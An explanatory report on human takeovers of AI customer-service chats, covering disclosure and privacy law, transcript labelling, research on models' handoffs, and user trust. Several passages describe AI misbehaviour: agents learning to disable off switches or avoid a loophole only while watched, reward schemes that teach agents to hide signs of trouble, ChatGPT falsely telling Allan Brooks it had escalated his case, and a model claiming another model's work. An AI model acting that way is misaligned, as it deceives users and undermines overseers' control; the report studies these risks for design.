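From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state will learn how often chatbots displayed a phone number, but not how many people called it or reached someone. Operators that want to know whether referrals work will need to track those outcomes themselves.

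Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that tries to have a counsellor take over the chat in a crisis must still refer the user to a crisis service, so the counsellor should leave the crisis number on the screen.

### Reading and recording the conversation

A notice that an AI is answering doesn't tell users that staff may read what they write. In the EU, the GDPR requires a company to explain why it collects personal data, on what legal basis, and which outside organisations will receive it. The European Commission treats these duties as separate from the AI notice required by Article 50 of the AI Act. A bank whose supervisors read live chats to prevent fraud should therefore tell customers so, even if it already labels the chat "AI assistant".

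Health information has stronger protection, which matters when users talk about suicide. An operator usually needs explicit consent or another exception to use it. One exception lets an operator use health data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most people typing to a chatbot can consent, so an operator can't rely on this exception to read every distressing conversation.

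Users may also be able to discover a hidden takeover afterwards. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, but generally not which employees. A user who suspects that a person wrote some of the AI's replies could make a similar request, so an operator in the EU should assume that some users will eventually see its takeover records.

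Many US lawsuits over chat services rely on California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. The act prohibits outsiders from reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation. A claim covering 10,000 chats could reach $50 million, which helps explain why companies take even weak cases seriously.

A company can't eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of, so the suits are unlikely to target a supervisor it employs. They usually claim instead that the supplier of the chat software is an outsider, and their outcomes have varied. In February 2023, one federal judge in California dismissed a customer's complaint about chats on clothing chain Hot Topic's website, while another let the same customer's similar case against the tyre maker Goodyear go ahead.

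In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers of several companies sued Google, alleging that its AI software had listened to their service calls. The judge let the case proceed because Google could have used the calls for its own purposes, which was enough at that stage whether or not it had done so. Later that year, in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a federal appeals court ruled for the shoe company Converse because it found no evidence that Salesforce, which supplied the chat software, had read the customer's messages in transit.

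An operator faces more risk if its supervisors work for an outside firm, or if its software supplier can train models on the chats. Asking for consent early enough can reduce that risk. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a case about recording a website visit, the same appeals court held that consent must come before the recording. A message such as "I'm Priya, and I've read your messages" comes too late to get permission for reading them. An operator needs the notice at the start for this reason as well as for privacy.

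### Human work presented as automation

In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete purchases on other companies' websites for its users. According to the prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI placed the orders, when contractors in the Philippines placed them by hand and the real rate of automation was effectively zero.

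The charges concern what Saniger told investors. He had said the company could grow without hiring a worker for every few orders, so false claims about automation affected the value of the shares they bought. Prosecutors didn't have to show that Nate's users had lost anything or that anyone should have told them who was placing their orders.

A conviction would therefore not make hidden takeovers illegal. An operator could truthfully tell its investors that staff write 40 percent of its chatbot's replies and still let every user believe the AI wrote them all. A user who had confided in the chatbot because they thought no person was involved might have a serious complaint, even though the investors would have none.

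## What the model does after a person has written in its place

When Priya, the bank's supervisor, leaves the chat, the agent has to continue a conversation she partly wrote. Suppose her last message was "The £2,400 is on hold. I'll call you before 4 pm, and please don't pay him until we've spoken." Ten minutes later the customer asks, "Are you still going to call me?" The agent's answer depends largely on how the software stored Priya's words.

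A chat model keeps no memory between replies. Each time the customer writes, the operator's software sends the model a transcript of the conversation so far, and the model generates the next reply. Each message in the transcript has a speaker label, usually "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the customer or "assistant" for the model's own replies. Results from tools such as the payment system often have their own label. The software attaches these labels, and the model has no separate record to check them against. If Priya types a message and the software labels it "assistant", the model receives it in the same form as a message it wrote itself.

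### Three ways to store the supervisor's words

The software can store Priya's messages as the model's own, store them under her name, or replace them with a summary. The table shows replies the model might give in each case, inferred from what the transcript would contain rather than taken from tests.

| How the software stores Priya's messages | "Are you still going to call me?" | "He's sent an invoice. Can you release the payment?" |
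|---|---|---|
| As the model's own | "Yes, I'll call before 4 pm", or "I can't make phone calls" | "Thanks, that clears it up. I'll release it now" |
| Under Priya's name | "Priya said she would call before 4 pm" | "Priya put it on hold, so I'll pass the invoice to her" |
| As the summary "Staff put the payment on hold and will follow up" | "Someone will be in touch", with no time | "Staff put it on hold", with no idea who can lift it |

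If the software stores Priya's words as the model's own, "I'll call you" appears to be the agent's promise. The agent may repeat the promise, which it can't keep, or withdraw it even though Priya intends to call. The hold also looks like the agent's decision, so the agent might reverse it if the customer gives a good reason. If Priya introduced herself, the transcript shows the assistant claiming to be a person called Priya, and the model may keep answering as her.

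A separate label avoids these problems because "I" clearly means Priya. Some software accepts only the standard labels, so an operator may have to put her words in a user message with her name in front. That is safe only if the software adds the name itself and blocks imitations. Otherwise the customer, perhaps taking dictation from the man on the phone, could type "Priya, fraud team: payment approved". If the software leaves the name out, the model may treat her promise to call the bank as the customer's.

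A proper note for the agent's return would include the time of the call, the request not to pay and the name of whoever can lift the hold. A summary that keeps these details can be as good as the full messages, but the agent can't check wording that the summary leaves out. If the customer says "She told me it was fine to pay him in cash", only the original messages would show that Priya never said that.

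### Can a model tell that someone else wrote its lines?

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model notices when a message under its label isn't its own. They first found harmless questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. They then replaced the model's earlier text with text that argued for the opposite choice and let the model continue.

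When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted any of its text, it never disowned text that was its own. But when inserted text opposed its preference, it recognised the insertion in only 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the researchers had put the text. Storing a supervisor's message as the model's own most resembles the trials in which the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply. In 28 percent of those trials, Opus went back to its usual preference without identifying the reply as inserted.

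This could be a problem after a takeover, because supervisors often step in when they disagree with what the agent is about to do. If the bank's agent was inclined to complete the payment, it may go back to trying to complete it after Priya leaves, without detecting that someone else made the decision. A preference about video games is much weaker than a bank's instruction, so we can't infer much from the 28 percent about how often this would happen.

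Models also rarely mention possible tampering unprompted. In another experiment, 14 models continued conversations, most of which contained one assistant reply that the researchers had replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at spotting replacements when asked, rating a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its continuations.

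Asking a model afterwards what it wrote is also unreliable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown successful programming work by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the work as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." After a hidden takeover, the bank's agent might similarly tell the customer that it had spotted the fraud itself.

The main replacement replies came from other models, so the experiment didn't test how models react to a supervisor. Some of the original conversations came from OASST1, a collection in which volunteers wrote the assistant's replies. The models therefore continued some human-written turns and hardly ever commented on them either, but the researchers didn't report results for those turns separately.

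A model can respond differently to its own text without mentioning the difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next words. Entropy was lowest for Llama's own answers, and the assistant label lowered it further. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, showed almost no difference between its own text and others'. Both the label and the real author therefore affect the model's certainty about the next word, but these results don't show whether it would keep Priya's promise.

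The closest evidence on promises comes from NatWest, a British bank. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which one model wrote every reply with conversations in which a different model wrote all the replies before the last. On a test of following instructions that built up over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pairing. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, compared with about four expected by chance.

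In a second test, models answered questions about a passage that stayed in the transcript. The last model sometimes stuck to an earlier answer instead of checking the passage again. Khraishi and colleagues interpret this as the model treating previous answers, including implied commitments, as settled. If the agent treats a supervisor's messages the same way, it may respect Priya's promise, but it may also repeat any mistake she made, even when the payment record contradicts it.

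The bank should therefore store Priya's messages under her name. It should also log who wrote each turn and check the first replies after a change of writer, as Khraishi and colleagues advise for switches between models. They also suggest replaying old conversations through a new model before using it. The bank could likewise replay its past takeovers, storing the supervisor's words in each of the three ways, and count how often the agent keeps the promise. This would test human-written turns, which these experiments did not.

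### When one agent inherits another's work

Labels determine who seems to have said something, but the amount of history the model receives also matters. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, August 2026) measured what happens when one AI model takes over another's unfinished programming task. The study used 500 real software problems whose solutions can be checked with automatic tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, started the work, and Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger one, took over at one of seven points. Opus always received the files Haiku had changed, but the researchers varied what information it received about how Haiku had made those changes.

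| Who did the work | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 60.6% | $0.41 |
| Opus alone | 78.8% | $0.72 |
| Opus, with Haiku's full transcript | 69.3% | $1.62 |
| Opus, with the full transcript and a notice | 70.5% | $1.67 |
| Opus, with a summary by Haiku | 71.5% | $0.75 |
| Opus, with its own summary of Haiku's work | 69.6% | $0.98 |
| Opus, with the changed files but no transcript | 72.1% | $0.94 |

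The figures are averages over the tasks Haiku hadn't finished when Opus took over. Handing over the full transcript closed slightly less than half the gap between the two models and cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. Much of the extra cost came from processing the long history, which made each of Opus's steps 2.2 times as expensive as with Haiku's summary. In a closely related comparison, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work, and solved about 79 percent of the tasks.

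The notice, which told Opus that a previous agent using a different model had done the earlier work, raised the success rate by 1.2 points. That improvement could be chance. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition and gave no margin of error for the notice, but similar comparisons had margins of 1.5 to 1.9 points. Removing the transcript gave a clearer benefit. It also helped with a second pair of models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, where success rose from 67.5 percent with the full transcript to 79.7 percent without it. Removing the earlier mistakes from view seems to help more than telling the model that another agent made them.

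By contrast, the full transcript helped when the stronger model went first. On a different selection of the tasks, Haiku solved 54.6 percent alone. When it continued Opus's work, it solved 65.6 percent with the full transcript and 60.9 percent without it. A good predecessor's history is therefore worth keeping, which suggests that the bank should keep Priya's messages in full and condense the agent's failed attempts from before she arrived.

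That advice is an inference, because every handoff in the study was between models. Programming also differs from conversation. Ganz and colleagues tried 535 other tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one message at a time, as customers tend to do. Given the full history, Opus closed 86 percent of the gap on these tasks, and this cost less than using Opus throughout. It did so partly because no model could solve the tasks until the last message arrived, and Opus had taken over by then. The programming result is therefore not a good reason for an operator to delete its chat history.

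### Can an agent learn to avoid takeovers?

None of these experiments changed the model. When the conversation ends, the agent has learned nothing from Priya unless the operator uses the transcript to train a later version. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. If takeovers reduce its reward, the agent might learn to prevent them.

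In *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagined a person with a red button that stops an agent during a harmful series of actions. An agent that expects a reward from finishing may learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

Suppose an agent can take route A or route B. Partway along route A it can continue and earn 10, or stop and earn nothing, and a supervisor makes it stop half the time. Route B pays 7 and has no interruptions. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, value route A differently because they make different assumptions about the agent's next action:

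- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action. On route A that is to continue, so the route is worth max(10, 0) = 10, and the agent keeps using it.
- Standard Sarsa counts the action that really followed, including a forced stop. Route A is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the agent switches to route B.

While the interruptions continue, the Q-learning agent gets an average reward of only 5, so it would do better on route B. The benefit to the supervisor is that the agent doesn't change its route to avoid interruptions. If the supervisor stops interrupting, the agent will already be on the better route. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa is too after a small change. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the agent must still explore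 enough and that the supervisor can't interrupt it all the time during learning. An agent that never reached the end of route A would never discover that the reward there is 10.

As with the chat transcript, what the agent learns also depends on whether the software's record of an interruption separates the agent's choices from the supervisor's. If the software logs a forced stop as the agent's next action, Q-learning ignores the stop. But if it logs only that route A gave no reward on the interrupted trip, Q-learning will average the trips and value the route at 5, just as Sarsa does.

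In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested more algorithms in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent could disable its own off switch before a supervisor used it. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, but those trained with standard Sarsa or an evolution strategy disabled it. An evolution strategy tries many variations of an agent and keeps those that earn the most total reward.

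Another of their tests gave the agent a task with a loophole. The supervisor first watched the agent in a simulation and stopped it from doing the real task if it used the loophole there. The Q-learning agent tried to use the loophole in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor always caught it. The agent trained with an evolution strategy avoided the loophole in the simulation and then used it in the real task, which earned the most reward. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable even though it earned less, because its behaviour makes the flaw in its rewards obvious.

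Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a third simulated world, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. The agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they also ignored how it changed their actions.

### How far this carries over to language models

These proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate value for every action in every situation and try each one repeatedly. That is impossible in open-ended conversation, so the proofs don't apply directly to a chat agent. Developers usually train language models to imitate good replies or to produce replies that score well, often with methods that adjust the probability of each reply directly. Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of such a method, REINFORCE. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

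The concern about rewards still seems relevant, although what follows is inference. Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of difficult refund cases alone, and 90 percent are solved if a person takes over. The operator gives the agent 1 point for each solved case, whoever solved it, and deducts a penalty for each takeover. With a penalty of 0.1, a takeover earns 0.8 points on average and working alone earns 0.6, so the agent has an incentive to seek takeovers. With a penalty of 0.5, a takeover earns 0.4 and the agent has an incentive to avoid them, while a penalty of 0.3 makes the two options equal.

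A penalty that reflects the real cost of staff time could teach the agent to ask for help at the right moments. The penalty is riskier when an alarm or a supervisor starts the takeover, because the agent can then score higher by hiding signs of trouble. The bank's agent might stop asking who is on the phone, since the answers often bring in Priya. Training could make it ask less often because the question tended to lower its score, even if it had no wish to escape supervision.

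The bank could instead ask reviewers whether each of the agent's messages before the takeover was right, given the information the agent had at the time. That takes more work than using the customer's final rating, but it doesn't reward the agent for Priya's success or penalize it because she stepped in.

### Training on the supervisor's replies

Supervisors' messages are appealing training data because they show what a person did in cases the agent found hard, but they are a skewed sample, since supervisors choose which conversations to enter. Suppose 10,000 customers mention being in a hurry and 200 of them, or 2 percent, are victims of fraud. Supervisors enter 400 of these conversations, 160 of which involve fraud. An agent trained only on those 400 will learn from data in which 40 percent of hurried customers are victims. It may then treat many people who are only paying a builder as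 fraud victims.

The bank can correct this by giving more weight to conversations that supervisors were less likely to enter. They entered 80 percent of the frauds but only about 2.4 percent of the honest cases (240 of 9,800), so each fraud in the data should count 1.25 times and each honest case about 41 times. To know those rates, the bank has to find out what happened in the conversations that nobody entered. It could review a random sample of them, which would also give it examples in which the agent was right to carry on alone.

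Supervisors' replies can be poor training examples even when they were right at the time. "Sorry about the confusion earlier" makes sense after the agent has made a mistake, but an agent that learns the phrase may apologise for mistakes nobody made. An agent that learns from "I'm Priya, and I work for the bank" may claim to be human. On Taobao, workers took less initiative after emotional alarms, so training on those replies could teach an agent to do less for angry customers.

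Plus One, a warehouse robotics company, filters the data it collects from human interventions. In Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, the company's Nieves explains that people help its robots with unfamiliar packages, but that "we do not want the AI to learn from every one of these interventions." The company is describing its own practice in a neighbouring field, and it gives no figures on whether the filtering helps. A chat operator has at least as much reason to filter, because many of its supervisors' replies are true only when a person sends them.

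### When the agent claims that help is coming

"I've passed this to the fraud team" is one of those replies. Priya can send it after making a phone call, but an agent can produce the same sentence without having contacted anyone.

In 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions for nearly a month, including that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed, with Brooks's permission, more than a million words of these conversations. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would immediately "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review.

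Brooks doubted this and asked if it was true. ChatGPT insisted that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot couldn't start a human review or detect whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Those systems might still have flagged this one. Adler describes another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

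Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After some automated messages, the team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he wrote again to ask them to escalate the case, he received general advice about chatbots making mistakes. So even if the claim of escalation had been true, it would have meant little unless the people receiving the case were ready to deal with it.

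Adler's account doesn't establish why ChatGPT made these claims. One plausible explanation is that models learn from many texts in which human staff say they have escalated a problem, so a model may say the same when it fits the conversation, even if nothing has happened. Storing a supervisor's words as the model's own could add to the problem. If Priya puts the payment on hold in another system and writes "I've put it on hold", the transcript will show an assistant that announced an action without using a tool. The model may do the same the next time the customer asks for something. This is also an inference, which an operator could test.

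Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A statement about human review can now be true for one user and false for another, because OpenAI's staff review some conversations for users with a trusted contact. ChatGPT can also miss a feature that exists, as it did when it first told NPR's colleague that it didn't see the trusted-contact feature.

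The agent still can't learn from a list of features whether a particular request succeeded. The bank's agent should have a tool that requests a supervisor and returns a definite result, such as "request received at 10:02, nobody free, expected wait six minutes". The agent can then repeat that result to the customer. The software can also hold back any message in which the agent claims to have escalated the conversation if the log contains no matching request. This matters most for users who would stop looking for help elsewhere because they believe someone is coming.

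The bank could test the agent by making the tool fail in simulated conversations. Testers could ask for a person, ask whether the request went through, and return later for an update, as Brooks did. A single question would not be enough, since ChatGPT gave him false assurances at all three points.

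## How a takeover changes what users trust and rely on

Suppose Priya steps in, the man on the phone hangs up and the customer keeps the £2,400. The customer may change their opinion of the agent that was about to let the payment through, the supervisor who stopped it and the bank that had her watching. A week later, the customer asks the agent whether a text message about a parcel is genuine. Whether they believe the answer, check it or ask for Priya depends on which of those opinions has changed.

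### Four possible effects

| Effect | What the user learns from the takeover | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed error | The agent couldn't cope | Trust in the agent falls, and the user follows fewer of its answers |
| Visible oversight | The operator has people watching | Trust in the operator rises, whatever happens to trust in the agent |
| Safety net | A person may catch the next mistake too | The user checks less and follows more wrong answers |
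| Shortcut | A person can help, and quickly | The user asks for a person earlier next time |

All four effects could happen to the same customer. An exposed error makes people rely on the agent less and a safety net makes them rely on it more, so an average that shows no change could hide two strong effects that cancel out. Each effect also requires the user to notice the takeover.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects after real takeovers of AI chats. The Taobao research covered real takeovers, but it measured satisfaction rather than trust. The nearest evidence comes from studies of chatbots that failed without anyone stepping in, of people who looked at screenshots of handovers, and of cars.

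### What a failure does to trust in the agent

In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) asked 257 people in the UK to do three tasks with an invented bank's chatbot. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the user to rephrase it and then said it couldn't help. About half of the participants had serious tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the rest had routine ones, such as asking about loan rates. At the end, all participants rated how much they could depend on the chatbot, from 1 to 7.

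| Overall trust | No failure | First task failed | Second task failed | Third task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious tasks | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Routine tasks | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The chatbot lost 0.8 or 0.9 points when it failed the first task, even though it then completed two tasks without a mistake. It lost about twice as many when it failed the last task. The seriousness of the tasks made no significant difference.

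After each task, participants also rated their trust for that task alone. This rating fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 after a failure, almost the bottom of the scale, and rose back to between 5.0 and 6.1 after the next success. An earlier experiment with 251 people by Law, Følstad and van As had suggested the same recovery. But the second rating was about a different task, so participants hadn't necessarily forgiven the failure. They may have trusted the chatbot with car insurance but still not with the unknown transaction, which would be sensible given what they had seen.

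A takeover could prevent this recovery, because if the supervisor finishes the conversation, the user's last experience of the agent is its failure. Giving the agent a simple task afterwards would let the user see it succeed, and might restore some overall trust. But explaining how to download a statement doesn't show that the agent can spot fraud, so the operator should be wary of using an easy success to win back overall trust.

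Users may trust a chatbot less when it passes a problem to staff. If a participant reported an unknown payment out of their account, the chatbot's correct answer was that a member of staff would look into it and reply later. In the group with no failures, trust averaged 4.5 for this task, compared with 5.9 for the task before it. Følstad and colleagues put this down to the task, which participants considered complex and risky. Participants may also have been disappointed to be promised help later when they wanted it right away.

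### Trust after failures and takeovers in cars

In Følstad and colleagues' study, late failures may have looked worse partly because participants whose last task had failed rated their overall trust straight afterwards, while the others had since seen the chatbot succeed. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, avoided this problem by asking participants to rate their trust eight times. They put 40 people in a driving simulator with an automated car that twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in a 15-minute drive. Trust fell at once when the car swerved and later recovered fully, and the timing of the failure made no difference.

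Ebinger and colleagues also recorded how closely drivers monitored the car. Monitoring rose as soon as the swerving began and fell as soon as it ended, but the trust they reported recovered more slowly. If chat users behave similarly, a takeover might make them careful only for the rest of that conversation, even if they still report low trust in a survey the next day.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found a different gap between what people say and do. The 42 participants started with either too much trust or too little, and watched 30 videos of takeovers in which the system was 95, 80 or 70 percent accurate. The trust they reported soon matched the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on how much they had trusted it at the start. A user who has relied on the bank's agent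 for a year might likewise admit after a takeover that it makes mistakes, but keep relying on it.

Those experiments used failures or videos. Trust doesn't always fall when drivers have to take over themselves. Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust fell after the car asked the driver to take over, then recovered before the next request or drive. In *Trust in automation before and after the experience of take over*, people reported more trust after a simulated motorway drive with three takeovers than before it, although they expected less of a safety benefit from automation. They may simply have got used to the car. General trust didn't change significantly in *Under pressure*, where simulated cars had a ransomware attack or a screen failure. Drivers who left the car in control after a failure reported more trust than those who took over. This fits earlier research, cited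 in *Do you trust me?*, that links higher trust to slower takeovers and to doing nothing.

Needless takeovers may themselves reduce trust. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes an experiment that used false and missed alarms to produce different levels of trust, because earlier work had shown that both reduce it. Følstad and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms reduced trust more than missed alarms did. A customer whose builder is waiting for a deposit may therefore trust the bank's monitoring less after Priya interrupts, and take less notice of the next warning.

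A large difference between driving and chat qualifies all these results. A driver who takes over learns that they can handle the car's mistakes, whereas the bank's customer watched somebody else handle a mistake and learned little about whether they could have spotted it themselves.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

People may also abandon a good system because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

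If this finding holds for takeovers, users will turn away from an agent after seeing it replaced, even where it gives better answers than the staff do. Later work suggests that this depends on the circumstances. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Chatbots as decision aids* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) describes research on the opposite effect, "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, even when the question was whether two people would be attracted to each other. The studies cited in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) had mixed results on whether people prefer advice from humans or from AI.

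These findings are compatible if people expect a lot of a machine until they see it fail. The participants in the 2015 study had seen the model's errors, whereas those in experiments on appreciation usually hadn't. A takeover may be the moment when a user first sees the AI fail.

Amiot and colleagues compared how readily people follow a chatbot and a person, which bears on how much weight users give a human supervisor. They asked 48 people 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness. The assistant was presented to half of them as a chatbot called COCCO and to the other half as a researcher called Hugo, but in both cases a person sent the messages and followed the same script. When the assistant objected to an answer, participants changed it 63.7 percent of the time for COCCO and 31 percent for Hugo. When it objected without giving a hint, they did so 50 percent of the time for COCCO and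 12.8 percent for Hugo. Participants argued more with Hugo, sending him 75 messages that justified their answers, compared with 4 to COCCO.

Priya might therefore persuade fewer customers by writing "please don't pay him" under her own name than under the agent's. That would be a weak argument for hiding her, because each group had only 24 people, they had nothing to lose, and nobody took over a conversation. Hugo also replied about ten seconds more slowly, which could have made him seem less sure. The assistant objected to right and wrong answers alike, so people who gave way to COCCO weren't showing good judgement. A customer who drops a payment only because a machine objected may drop the builder's deposit as easily.

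### Does a visible person help the operator?

If a person's presence reassures users, the operator should benefit more than the agent. Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*. They showed 150 Dutch speakers screenshots of invented customer service chats in which something had gone wrong. The chatbot then asked the customer to rephrase the question, gave a list of options or offered to bring in a member of staff. Every participant rated all three responses.

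| Average rating, out of 7 | Rephrase | List of options | Member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.02 | 5.28 | 5.57 |
| Attitude to the brand | 4.81 | 5.12 | 5.62 |
| Satisfaction | 5.51 | 5.61 | 5.73 |

Offering customers a person, rather than asking them to rephrase, raised their attitudes to the brand by 0.8 points and their trust in the chatbot by 0.55. The differences in satisfaction could be due to chance. The effect on trust disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, so they advise caution. But each person rated all three responses, so differences in age between people can't explain why the same person preferred one response to another. In this kind of test, adjusting for age can hide a real difference unless the researchers first subtract the average age from each person's age.

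The participants didn't have to wait for anyone, and every chat included a failure and ended with the problem solved. The experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that offers to connect them with a person to one that asks them to try again. It can't show whether a takeover leaves trust higher than it was before anything went wrong.

Real handovers often go less smoothly. Customer Experience Dive reports on a survey of 1,000 consumers by Liveops, which supplies customer service staff. Only 10 percent said handoffs from automated support were always smooth, and the biggest complaint was having to explain the problem again. The survey also suggests that consumers can lose trust in a brand even if a person later resolves the problem. Liveops stands to gain if companies use more human staff, and consumers' recollections are weak evidence of what a particular takeover did. But Braggaar and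 colleagues cite research consistent with this, in which customers blamed the company for a bad outcome when they had dealt with its chatbot but not when they had dealt with an employee.

How the person comes to join the conversation may also matter. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined the reverse situation, in which an AI backs up a human expert. After a successful medical case, people were more willing to use the expert again if the AI had checked the work automatically than if the expert had worked alone. They were no more willing if the expert had asked the AI for help. Some participants described the automatic check as a safeguard, while several thought that an expert who asked for help might be unsure or inexperienced. The analysis was exploratory, and only two of the twelve comparisons showed a clear difference,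 both in the medical case.

If people judge an AI agent in the same way, a bank will gain more by presenting its supervisors as a routine part of the service than by having the agent say it is stuck. "A member of our team checks new payments like this one" would reassure customers more than "I'm not able to handle this". But the bank should use the first message only if it is true, and an agent that is stuck should admit it.

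### Do users check less when a person is watching?

The safety-net effect would be the most dangerous of the four because it could look like success, as it did in the invented figures for the bank's agent. The trust that some of Sona's users gained after a clinician's call carries the same risk.

Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose a customer thinks that the agent is wrong one time in 20 and that following a wrong answer would cost £40. Checking an answer is then worth £2 on average, if it always catches the mistake. If the customer believes that supervisors catch 90 percent of mistakes before they do any harm, checking is worth only 20p, and most people wouldn't bother. But if supervisors actually catch only 30 percent, checking is still worth £1.40. The customer's error is overestimating the supervisors, which a takeover encourages because people remember the mistake Priya caught and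 don't hear about the ones she missed.

No published experiment seems to have told a randomly chosen group of chat agent users that a person was monitoring the agent, and then counted how many wrong answers they followed. The experiment with Lisa's notices came close but didn't measure whether customers followed wrong answers. Research on reliance has mostly tested other interventions, such as the warnings, sources and explanations in the experiments that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates. Even the more basic idea that trusting people check less is poorly tested. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the reliance studies it reviews don't test this directly in everyday chatbot use.

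The best available evidence on whether people check a chatbot's answers comes from Yazan and colleagues, who used a browser extension to record which pages people opened during their experiment with warm and neutral chatbots. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more checked less and agreed with more of the wrong answers. The researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because checking had exposed the chatbot's mistakes.

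If bank customers behave like the study's participants, news of a human monitor will barely affect those who never check, since they can't check any less. It could matter most for people like the 54 participants who checked only some answers. Those who always check might also check less, though their habit seems to depend little on the question. An average across all users would therefore understate the effect on those who change. It would also be a mistake to count every visit to another page as protection, because participants who consulted a second AI source were more accurate, while those who consulted ordinary websites were not.

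Another experiment shows that people can rely on an AI more because it sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Some had an AI that advised on every decision. The others learned that their AI would give advice only when its input would help. On two of the first six decisions, it showed them "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI urged everyone to change their choice.

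| Switched to the AI's choice | AI always advised | AI sometimes held back |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall among the less confident could be. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people found it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and that the gaps gave them a rest. The researchers chose the gaps at random, so the remaining advice was no better than before, but confident people might also have accepted more of it because they thought the AI had held back its doubtful advice.

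No person stepped in here, but a takeover can give users a similar impression. A customer who sees the agent hand over a difficult case may conclude that it recognises difficult cases, and that anything it answers alone must be safe. That conclusion is sound only if the agent asks for help when it is likely to be wrong, and the tests of agents' confidence described earlier suggest that agents often don't. If an alarm or Priya's own judgement prompted the takeover, it is no evidence that the agent can recognise difficult cases.

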